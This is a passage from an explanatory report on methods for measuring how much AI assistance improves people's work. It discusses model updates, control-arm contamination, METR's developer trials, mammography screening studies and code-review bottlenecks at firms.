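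Evidence on language models covers shorter periods. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a study of Microsoft's Copilot assistant by Dillon and colleagues, in which regular users spent 31% less time on email each week. Their time in meetings didn't change significantly over six months. The 2025 paper gives the email saving as a single figure for the whole period, so readers can't tell from it whether the saving grew or shrank. The figure is also for regular users, and people who found the assistant disappointing may have stopped using it regularly.

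Longer studies are on the way. For *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), the Center for Global Development, a think tank, examined 741 planned or ongoing AI trials in economics. Their average planned length is 11.3 months, including recruitment and follow-up, so participants may use the AI for much less time. Eleven months is also long enough for the leading companies to release more than three generations of models.

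### When the model changes during the study

Paskov and colleagues point out that a model can also change without a new release, because providers may alter its hidden instructions, safety filters or connected tools. Such changes probably won't affect a one-hour laboratory study, but they may affect a three-month one.

An update to the model during a study can make the result misleading, even if it reaches everyone at once and so leaves the comparison fair. Suppose a model raises scores by 10 points at first, but only by 4 after an update makes it refuse more questions. If everyone uses the old version for half of the study and the new version for the other half, the measured effect averages 7 points. This accurately estimates the effect of access over those months, but neither version had that effect, and anyone deciding whether to use the current version should expect a gain of 4 points.

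Updates threaten validity more when they reach only some participants. If a study compares two rival assistants and only one is updated, researchers can no longer tell which of the original versions was better. If paying subscribers within one AI arm get the new version first, comparing them with participants on the old version would introduce selection bias. Comparing the whole AI arm with the control arm would still be fair, but it would measure the effect of a mixture of versions.

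A model update can also be mistaken for a novelty or learning effect. If the effect of AI help falls from 10 points to 4 in the third month, participants may have lost interest, or an update may have made the model worse. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning participants to start at different times, with a control group for each start date. For example, half might start in January and half in March, with an update on 1 March. If the March starters gain only 4 points in their first weeks, the update is the likely cause, because the tool is still new to them. If they gain 10, as the January starters did at first, the effect probably fades with use.

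It isn't clear how much difference model updates usually make. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined studies of programmers and found that the average productivity gain stayed at about 0.33 standard deviations as it added newer studies, up to 2025, even though models had improved greatly. It suggests that model capability may not be the main cause of the gains. However, each year's average includes all the earlier studies, which could easily hide an increase. If ten old studies averaged 0.3 and two new ones averaged 0.6, the combined figure would rise only to 0.35 with equal weights. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* also found no significant difference between studies of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, perhaps because the classroom tasks were easy enough for both. But Morabito and colleagues' randomised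 comparison, in which better models did produce better work, deserves more weight, because comparisons between separate studies also reflect differences in the participants and tasks.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted providers to guarantee access to a fixed version of a model for the length of a study. Where that isn't possible, researchers can record the version and date of every session, and give the model the same test questions each week to detect unannounced changes. Fixing the version makes the estimate easier to interpret, but a year-long study may end with a precise estimate for a model that hardly anyone still uses.

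## What happens to the comparison when people will not work without AI?

Using one model version throughout a study keeps the AI arm consistent, but the control arm can still change. Search engines and other everyday tools now contain AI, and some people refuse to work without a chatbot even when researchers pay them to.

### Uplift compared with what?

The same AI can have a large or a small uplift, depending on what the control arm may use. Suppose that 60% of people solve a certain problem with a new model:

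| The control arm has | Control arm's success rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 50 points | 6 |
| A search engine with plain links | 25% | 35 points | 2.4 |
| A search engine with AI answers | 40% | 20 points | 1.5 |
| Last year's model | 50% | 10 points | 1.2 |

Each row suits a different question. A comparison with no tools at all is rarely useful outside an exam, because nearly everyone can search the web. A developer deciding whether to release the new model needs the comparison in the last row, since people can already use the old one.

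The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed described control arms ranging from basic web search to help from human experts. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so uplift is "always relative to something". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers specify and justify their control condition.

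Comparing a model with a weaker model instead of with no AI can make a worrying uplift figure smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists a trial with an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. If both figures share a control arm, people with Opus 4 did about 1.5 times as well as people with Sonnet 4 (2.53 ÷ 1.70).

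Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large change. If five releases in a row each raise the success rate by a factor of 1.3, no single step looks alarming, but together they multiply the rate by 3.7. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Using a fixed reference point, such as the web as it was in 2023, avoids this problem and makes results comparable from year to year, although the comparison becomes less realistic over time.

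Measured uplift can be negative when the control group has a good alternative to AI. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people looked for a live event to attend. Those who had only a chat interface searched for longer than those with traditional search, and were less satisfied with both the search and the event they chose. The chatbot would probably have looked helpful if the control group had no search tool.

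Researchers can also test several comparisons at once. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) randomly assigned people with a medical question to plain search links, an AI overview or an AI copilot. A design like this separates the effect of the AI inside a search engine from the effect of the rest of the search engine, which an ordinary "web search" control arm does not.

### When AI reaches the control arm

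Paskov and colleagues distinguish contamination, in which control participants use an AI themselves, from spillover, in which AI affects them indirectly. For example, a student in the control arm might copy a method that a classmate learned from a chatbot. One interviewee expected much more cheating than in drug trials. Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug.

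Contamination shrinks the estimate in a predictable way. Suppose that using an AI raises people's success rate from 20% to 50%, a true effect of 30 points. In the AI arm, 90% of people use it, but so do 20% of the control arm:

$$\text{AI arm: } 0.9\times 50 + 0.1\times 20 = 47 \qquad\qquad \text{control arm: } 0.2\times 50 + 0.8\times 20 = 26$$

The measured effect is 21 points, and the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.8. In general, if $u_1$ is the share of the AI arm that uses AI and $u_0$ is the share of the control arm that does,

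$$\text{measured effect} = (u_1-u_0)\times\text{true effect}$$

If 60% of the control arm cheated by using AI, the measured effect would be 9 points instead of the full 30, and the researchers would need about eleven times as many participants to detect it. In a misuse study, they could easily conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

Researchers who know both shares can reverse the calculation by dividing 21 by 0.7 to get 30 again. This assumes that the people who cheat gain as much from the AI as everyone else, and that there is no spillover. Spillover is harder to rule out, because usage logs record who opened a chatbot but not who talked to a friend. Assigning each classroom or team as a whole to one arm keeps much of the spillover inside that arm.

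Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested giving the control arm locked-down laptops, blocking AI websites and scheduling the arms at different times. Some offered an "amnesty" after the study, when participants could admit to cheating without penalty. An amnesty is useful mainly for estimating $u_0$. Excluding the participants who confess is riskier, because it brings back selection bias, as any per-protocol analysis can. Bonuses for good work make cheating more tempting.

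### METR's first developer trial

The best-known trial of AI coding tools had little trouble with cheating, but its result surprised nearly everyone. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who maintain large open-source projects. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

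The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and broke up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed", with equal probability. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On "AI disallowed" tasks, they could not use generative AI but could still use search engines, some of which include AI. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

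They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. For a task that would take an hour without AI, the average results work out like this:

| | Change in time with AI allowed | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
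| Measured | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. The 19% estimate comes from a regression that adjusts for how long developers had expected each task to take without AI. Without that adjustment, tasks took 34% longer with AI allowed, partly because the tasks assigned to that condition by coin toss were, by chance, slightly harder.

Developers were free to ignore the AI, so being allowed to use it should not have slowed them down if they had always known when it would help. Becker and colleagues think that developers used it too much because they were over-optimistic about it. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found support for this one and four others. The developers knew their projects so well that they had little to gain from AI, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were big and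 complicated. The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, such as why a strange-looking line had to stay. It was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the result and starting again. The researchers call this analysis speculative because 16 people are too few for firm comparisons between subgroups.

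Cheating probably made the slowdown look slightly smaller. In recordings that the researchers labelled by hand, developers used AI on 3 of the 54 tasks where it was forbidden and did not use it on about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed. By the formula above, the measured slowdown would be about 78% (0.836 − 0.056) of the slowdown from actually using AI, which would then be about 24%. This estimate is rough because the 16% figure ignores AI autocomplete, which developers used on most of the AI-allowed tasks.

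Another objection, from the blogger Simon Willison, is that the developers may still have been learning to use the tools. A quarter of them were faster with AI, including the only one then known to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor. After publication, however, a second developer reported having had over 100 hours, and adding this person's tasks changes the estimate for experienced users from about 25% less time to roughly no change. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference to the study's result. A reply in *On METR's AI Coding RCT* adds that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better Cursor users. The expert forecasters predicted a large speed-up even though they believed that only a quarter of the developers had used Cursor before. Someone with hundreds of hours of practice might still do better.

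Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects that tasks done by the same person can affect one another, a form of spillover. A developer may be tired by the fourth task, or may have learned something from the third. In the trial, Cursor showed one developer a helper function in the project that the developer hadn't known about. A developer who learns of such a function during an AI-allowed task can use it in a later task without AI, which makes the AI look less useful than it is. Tiredness should affect both conditions about equally, unless developers saved one kind of task for when they were fresh. They could have, because they chose the order after the coin tosses, but none reported doing so.

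The small sample is a more serious limitation. The interval's lower end is only 2% more time, and a method that accounts for chance in which developers took part gives a somewhat wider interval, which might include no change. The trial is therefore strong evidence that these developers didn't get the speed-up they expected, and weaker evidence that AI slowed them down. The result also reflects early-2025 tools. The developers finished most of the tasks in February and March 2025, and Becker and colleagues said at the time that better models might soon speed up the same people on the same projects.

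### Feeling faster

METR (2025) also considers the evidence for the gap between belief and measurement stronger than the evidence for the exact slowdown, because even the favourable end of the interval is far from what the developers believed. The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the real times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, so they could distinguish longer tasks from shorter ones even though they misjudged how AI affected the time taken.

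It isn't clear why the developers still felt faster at the end. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken ease for speed. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests that they got something from it even if they didn't save time.

The gap between reported and measured speed-ups matters more now that surveys are easier to run than trials. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said that they worked three times as fast with AI and that the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times as high. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind. Subtracting the gap found in 2025 would not correct these estimates, because the tools and participants were different. But it would be unwise to take the threefold speed-up at face value.

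### The second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Some of these projects were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. The procedure was much the same, but the pay was $50 an hour instead of $150. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* but warned readers not to rely on them.

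| | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR's post describes the returning developers' result as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread. The minus sign means that tasks took less time. The original group's estimate had therefore changed from a slowdown to a speedup, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, says that the follow-up left it "essentially unchanged", apparently because it misread the 18% as another slowdown.

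Both intervals from the second trial include the possibility of no change. Still, the time ratio fell by 31%, from 1.19 in the first trial to 0.82 among the returning developers, which is more than chance would easily produce. The rough interval for that drop is 5% to 50% if we treat the two results as independent. The main worry, more than chance, is that six of the original developers are missing from the second result and those who returned were paid a third as much as before.

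METR judged the data unreliable mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to join a study that would take it away for half of their tasks. One of the original developers was torn, wanting to help but saying "I really like using AI!" Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Developers had also withheld tasks in the first trial, on a smaller scale. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

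The pay cut probably made both problems worse, although METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause. METR can't separate the effects of the two causes because it cut everyone's pay at once.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin toss assigned them to work without AI, and one completed none of their no-AI tasks. If people give up on the longest no-AI tasks, the ones they finish are unusually short, which makes AI look slower than it is. Time had also become harder to measure, because many developers now used agents, AI systems that carry out a task by themselves for a while, and worked on something else in the meantime. If an agent runs for 40 minutes of a one-hour task, the developer has spent 20 minutes on it but may report 60.

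### How withheld tasks hide the benefit

Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the study. Suppose that a developer has 100 hours of work to do, measured by how long it would take without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of those hours and 60% on the other 40. The developer submits only the first 60 hours of work, because doing the rest unaided would be miserable. The researchers randomise those tasks properly and measure a saving of 10%, which is right for the tasks they have. The saving on all of the developer's work is

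$$0.6\times 10\% + 0.4\times 60\% = 30\%$$

Researchers who know that 40% of the work is missing, but not how much AI helps with it, can at best give a range. If the saving on the missing work could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, the overall saving is between 6% and 42%.

This bias can make an improving AI appear to be getting worse. Suppose that a year earlier, AI saved 10% on the first 60 hours of work and only 25% on the other 40, and the developer was willing to submit all the tasks. The researchers would have measured the true saving, 16%. A year later, the true saving has risen to 30%, but the measured saving has fallen to 10%, because the developer now withholds the tasks on which the saving grew most.

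The same arithmetic applies to people who refuse to take part. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit, and based on its interviews, it believes AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. That seems right, but the lower bound isn't guaranteed. Developers who are out of practice at coding without AI would take longer on the no-AI tasks, which would exaggerate the benefit. Some developers also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, so the completion times may not be comparable.

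The survey also doesn't show how large the bias is. It found that 30% to 50% of developers withheld some tasks, which doesn't mean that 30% to 50% of the work is missing. METR thinks the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks, though perhaps the most interesting ones.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looks for signs of this bias in METR's published data. With AI allowed, tasks took 6% less time across the whole sample, 12% less where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% less on the rest. The developer who gained most took an estimated 25% less time. If AI helps more where developers expect it to, the tasks they withhold because they expect large savings probably do have larger savings. But TFD gives no confidence intervals, and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a bigger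 difference.

TFD then made a rough guess at the effect without selection, by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. The missing tasks get a saving 7 points higher (12 − 5), and the missing developers get the same saving as the one who gained most. With the rounded figures, the steps are:

1. For developers like those in the study, average the 6% on submitted tasks with 13% on withheld ones, which gives 9.5%.
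2. For the missing developers, average 25% with 32%, which gives 28.5%.
3. Average the two groups, which gives 19%.

TFD reports 20%, but says this is not a best guess because its inputs deliberately lean towards a large speed-up. The missing share is probably less than half, and few of the absent developers are likely to gain as much as the biggest gainer out of 57. But the savings on withheld tasks may be far larger than any in the data. If the developer was right about the task that would have taken 20 hours unaided and 2 with AI, AI would have saved 90% of the time.

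Higher pay might bring some of these tasks and people back. Studies can also avoid the problem by letting everyone use AI. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) did this by randomising people between two models.

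## Have laboratory results for AI assistance held up in real workplaces and clinics?

A trial with willing participants and an intact control arm can still mislead if people use the AI differently in real work. One way to check is to compare a tool's results in experiments with its results in everyday use. Breast screening has the longest record for this comparison, because American regulators approved computer-aided detection (CAD) in 1998. CAD software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for the radiologist to look at again.

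### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Early experiments with CAD were encouraging. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women with and without the software. Doctors had found cancer in 31 of these women only after a negative screening result. The radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings with CAD and 32.2% without it, and 17 of the 19 improved. With CAD, the radiologists also would have recalled more of the healthy women for further tests, 23.9% instead of 16.9%.

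US Medicare began paying extra for computer-aided detection (CAD) in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare screening mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it, all from ordinary American practice between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it. They correctly cleared 91.6% of healthy women with CAD and 91.4% without it. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience with it doesn't explain the result.

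The worst result for CAD comes from the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without it. They detected 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues rightly advise caution about this subgroup, since mammograms were not randomly assigned to be read with CAD and radiologists may have used it for the difficult ones.

AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes more favorable field evidence from a group led by Matthew Gromet. Computer-aided detection (CAD) helped a single reader find more cancers with only a small rise in recalls. The article contrasts this with a 2007 study led by Joshua Fenton, which found no improvement in accuracy. Seven of the 43 facilities in the 2007 study adopted CAD. Afterwards, they cleared a smaller share of healthy women (87.2%, down from 90.2%) and did 20% more biopsies, but the number of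 cancers found per thousand mammograms only rose from 4.15 to 4.20.

Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, instead tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it. In their randomised trial of 31,057 women, one reader with CAD found almost the same number of cancers as two without. So the same kind of software could appear useless when added to a single radiologist's reading in America but useful when it replaced the second reader in Britain.

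### The same radiologists in both settings

In *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms in a laboratory after reading them in the clinic. On average, they did significantly better in the clinic, and they also differed less from one another there. One might expect the opposite, because people in a laboratory are rested and attentive.

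But Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that the nine radiologists had CAD in the clinic and not in the laboratory, so the two readings differed in more than the setting. In their own experiment, ten Australian readers each reread in the laboratory 200 mammograms that they had originally read in the clinic. Five had the women's earlier mammograms for comparison, as readers normally do, and their laboratory decisions agreed with their clinical ones at 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The other five did not have the earlier mammograms, and their agreement was 0.69. A separate group who read one set twice under identical conditions agreed with themselves at only 0.77, so most of the disagreement among the readers with earlier mammograms was ordinary inconsistency.

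Laboratory scores are much worse at predicting how well individual radiologists perform in the clinic. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) compared 83 radiologists' scores on test sets of about 110 mammograms with their clinical records. The correlation was about 0.15, both for detecting cancers and for clearing healthy women. For detection, it rose to 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.69) when the sets held only 15 cancers, many of them hard to see, but was close to zero when they held 30.

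Some of this weakness comes from noise in the clinical records. The average radiologist had seen only 26 cancers in three years, so few that luck could shift a detection rate by six or seven percentage points. Even a perfect test would correlate poorly with these records.

None of these three studies measured uplift. A gap between laboratory and clinical scores makes a laboratory estimate of uplift misleading only if the gap differs with and without AI.

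### What changes outside the laboratory

The most important change is how rare the disease is. In the experiment with 19 radiologists, about a quarter of the women had cancer, and CAD produced 58 extra detections and 118 extra false alarms, or two false alarms per cancer. In real screening, perhaps 5 women in 1,000 have cancer. If CAD changed the rates by the same amounts there, then among 1,000 women it would add

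$$0.099 \times 5 \approx 0.5 \text{ cancers} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.070\times 995 \approx 70 \text{ false alarms}$$

That is about 140 false alarms per cancer. This is only an illustration, because the cancers in the experiment were unusually hard to see. But Fenton's team used data from real facilities and estimated a similar 157 recalls for each additional cancer.

Radiologists may also search differently when cancer is rare. Miglioretti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Evans and others added 100 cancer cases to radiologists' normal work, slowly enough that only about 1% of mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of these cases, compared with 12% of the same cases in a test where half of the mammograms showed cancer. The two readings took place in different settings, so rarity may not fully explain the difference. Also, in a laboratory experiment with chest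 images, changing the share of abnormal cases had no effect on accuracy.

Errors also have no consequences in a laboratory. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five readers who could recall as many women as they liked recalled between 18.5% and 34%, while Australian practice aims for about 10% at a first screening. The researchers suggest that the rates were high partly because no real woman would get a worrying letter. The readers may also have expected more cancers than usual, and had no earlier mammograms to consult. A tool that prompts people to recall more patients will therefore seem less harmful in a laboratory than in a clinic.

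Time pressure is harder to assess. Soh and colleagues set no time limit, whereas *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week amid a staff shortage. A hurried reader may accept an alert without checking it, or dismiss alerts because checking takes too long. The comparisons above between laboratory and clinic didn't vary time pressure separately, so they can't show which happens more often.

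How radiologists treated the alerts probably mattered most for CAD. Lehman and colleagues work through an optimistic scenario in which the software catches one otherwise missed cancer in every 1,000 women but also puts 2,000 to 4,000 marks on healthy tissue. A radiologist who has rejected thousands of false marks is likely to reject the next one too, even if it is correct. The absence of a mark can also do harm. In an experiment Lehman and colleagues cite, radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had failed to mark it.

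### A modern system in Swedish screening

The MASAI trial tested a newer AI system in Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

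*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The first row below comes from an earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in an expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
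| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. Screening programmes exist to catch cancers before this happens. The researchers aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly succeeded because the upper limit was below 1.20. The interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, although ecancer, a cancer news site, reports simply that AI cut later diagnoses by 12%.

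The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), though it needs careful reading. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all cancers found, at screening or in the interval:

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4+1.55}\approx 80.5\% \qquad\qquad \frac{5.0}{5.0+1.76}\approx 74\%$$

Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would have risen to about 78%. Most of the gain therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the extra detections were a benefit because most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but small tumours are also the most likely to be harmless, and only longer follow-up can show whether finding them was a benefit.

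The saving in work is less debatable. Radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI arm, which would help a programme short of radiologists even if the two arms were equally good at preventing advanced cancer.

AI improved between CAD and MASAI, but other things changed as well. The newer system determined how much human attention each mammogram got, whereas CAD only added marks. MASAI also compared AI-supported screening with reading by two radiologists instead of one. Swedish radiologists recall far fewer women than American ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that describes the trial's first 80,033 participants, gives a recall rate of about 2%, compared with about 9% in Lehman and colleagues' American data. No trial has varied these factors one at a time.

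Studies that did not randomise women had results in the same direction as MASAI's. The expert panel cites two in which AI-supported reading found 17% and 18% more cancers. But AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, notes that MASAI covered one country and one round of screening, and that less experienced radiologists might get different results. The software has also changed since the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the trial's version with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, where screening most needs help.

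### Better than the person, or better than the AI?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on many tasks. Each experiment measured how people performed alone, how AI performed alone, and how the two performed together.

People with AI did better than people alone, by about 0.64 standard deviations. They did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. These findings come from the same experiments and don't conflict. Suppose people get 70% of answers right, an AI gets 85% and people using the AI get 80%:

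$$80-70=+10 \qquad\qquad 80-\max(70,85)=-5$$

An uplift study would report the 10-point gain over people working alone, while someone deciding whether to keep people involved at all would report the 5-point loss compared with the AI alone. Martech Zone, a marketing site, turns the second finding into the claim that combinations do worse "than either working alone", which would be true only if the people in the example scored below 70% with the AI's help.

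Comparing the combination with the better of people alone and AI alone is slightly unfair to the combination. When people and AI are about equally good, chance helps decide which scores higher, and the combination then has to beat whichever was luckier. AI alone is also often not an option, because the law requires a doctor's signature or the task involves physical work. In those cases, the relevant comparison is with people alone.

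Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to make a decision, such as choosing a diagnosis. Results were more promising when the task was to create something, such as a piece of text. According to MIT Sloan, where the researchers work, combinations also did best when people were better than the AI on their own. This makes sense if people who know a subject can tell when to overrule the AI. When the AI is better, a person who overrules it is more likely to be wrong than right, unless they can spot its mistakes.

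The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few can have involved a modern chatbot. Newer results are mixed. In the British medical trial described earlier, people using a model did far worse than the model alone, but novices with models beat the best model alone on one of the biology tests. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that pooling diagnoses from people and language models gave more accurate answers than either group alone, based on more than 40,000 diagnoses for 2,100 written cases. People and models tended to make different mistakes, which cancelled out.

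Pooling separate answers differs from giving someone a chatbot, because a doctor who sees the AI's answer first may adopt its mistake, and pooling can't then cancel the error. Some screening programmes have tried to keep the judgements separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which the AI acted as a third reader and the two radiologists could not see its results. If the AI flagged a mammogram that they had passed, the case still went to a joint discussion. An uplift study that gives everyone a chat window provides little evidence about how well such an arrangement would work.

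### When more code doesn't mean more software

An AI can improve a task without improving the organisation that the task is part of. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied this at 718 firms, using records of about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, which assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths. They analysed agents separately from simpler assistants, which suggest code as a programmer types.

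| Effect of adopting | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more (not significant) | 30% more |
| Commits (small saved changes) | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests (larger changes sent for review) | 5% more (not significant) | 23% more |
| Completed work items and projects | Slightly more (not significant) | Slightly more (not significant) |

For agents, the data rule out a rise in completed work of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton favour the explanation that code review became a bottleneck. Most firms require a colleague to check new code before it goes into the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

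Suppose a firm's programmers write 100 changes a week and its reviewers can check 110. If AI raises the number written to 130, the firm finishes

$$\min(130,\;110) = 110$$

which is 10% more than before. If AI-written changes also take 10% longer to check, reviewers get through only 100, and the firm gains nothing from programmers who are 30% more productive.

A randomised trial inside this firm could miss the problem completely. Suppose half of the programmers get the AI and write 65 changes a week, while the other half still write 50. Reviewers can check 110 of the 115, or about 96%. If they treat both groups alike, the AI arm finishes 62 changes and the control arm 48. The measured gain is 30%, although the firm as a whole is finishing only 10% more and would finish no more than that if everyone had the AI. Part of the measured gain arises because the AI arm's extra changes take up review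 time that the control arm would otherwise have had. The same kind of interference between arms occurs when a participant passes on an answer, but here it exaggerates the effect.

Some of the gap that Chen and Stratton found may have another cause. Lines of code are a poor measure of productivity because AI tools can produce long-winded code, so the 30% may overstate how much useful work programmers were doing. The 23% rise in pull requests is a better starting point and leaves a smaller gap to explain. Completed items might also have become bigger, although Chen and Stratton found no sign of this when they used a model to predict how long each would take an engineer. Any bottleneck may also be temporary, since firms can move people from writing code to reviewing it, or use AI to review it. The data end in March 2026, before many firms had much time to reorganise around agents.

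Task-level results, such as those from the developer trials that timed single tasks, are still evidence about those tasks. A company that wants to know whether it will ship more software needs to measure what it ships, and should also look for gains outside the task. In MASAI, for instance, much of the benefit to the screening programme was the time radiologists no longer had to spend reading mammograms.

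### Which laboratory results are likely to hold up?

This evidence supports using a realistic mix of cases in experiments. Test sets with fewer, harder-to-spot cancers predicted radiologists' clinical performance better than sets full of obvious ones, and CAD's false alarms seemed tolerable only when cancer was common. An experiment with a different mix can still be useful if it reports hit and false-alarm rates separately, because readers can then recalculate the results for the real mix, as above.

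Giving participants their usual information also seems to help laboratory results hold up, as providing earlier mammograms did in Soh and colleagues' study. Comparing AI assistance with what would really happen without it seems to help too. In Swedish breast screening, that means two radiologists reading each mammogram. A laboratory result for one step is safer to rely on when the next step, such as biopsy or code review, has spare capacity.

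The evidence for this list is thin and comes mainly from one branch of medicine and one set of software firms. Soh and colleagues had ten readers, and the confidence interval for their correlation of 0.46 runs from almost zero to strong. Nobody has scored the laboratory studies of a large number of AI tools on these features and checked which results held up in practice. Some small experiments have also predicted field results well without anyone taking special care. For example, a customer-support pilot with about 50 agents gave similar results to the roll-out across thousands, but it may have been realistic without special effort because it took place in the same company, with the same staff and customers.

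## Why did AI help novices on written biology tasks but hardly in a laboratory?

In mid-2025, two research groups gave novices much the same AI models and set them biology tasks. One group used written and computer-based tasks, and the novices did several times better with AI than without. The other put novices in a laboratory for eight weeks, and those with AI completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than those without. AI seemed able to replace much of a biologist's training in the first study but very little of it in the second.

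### Written tasks

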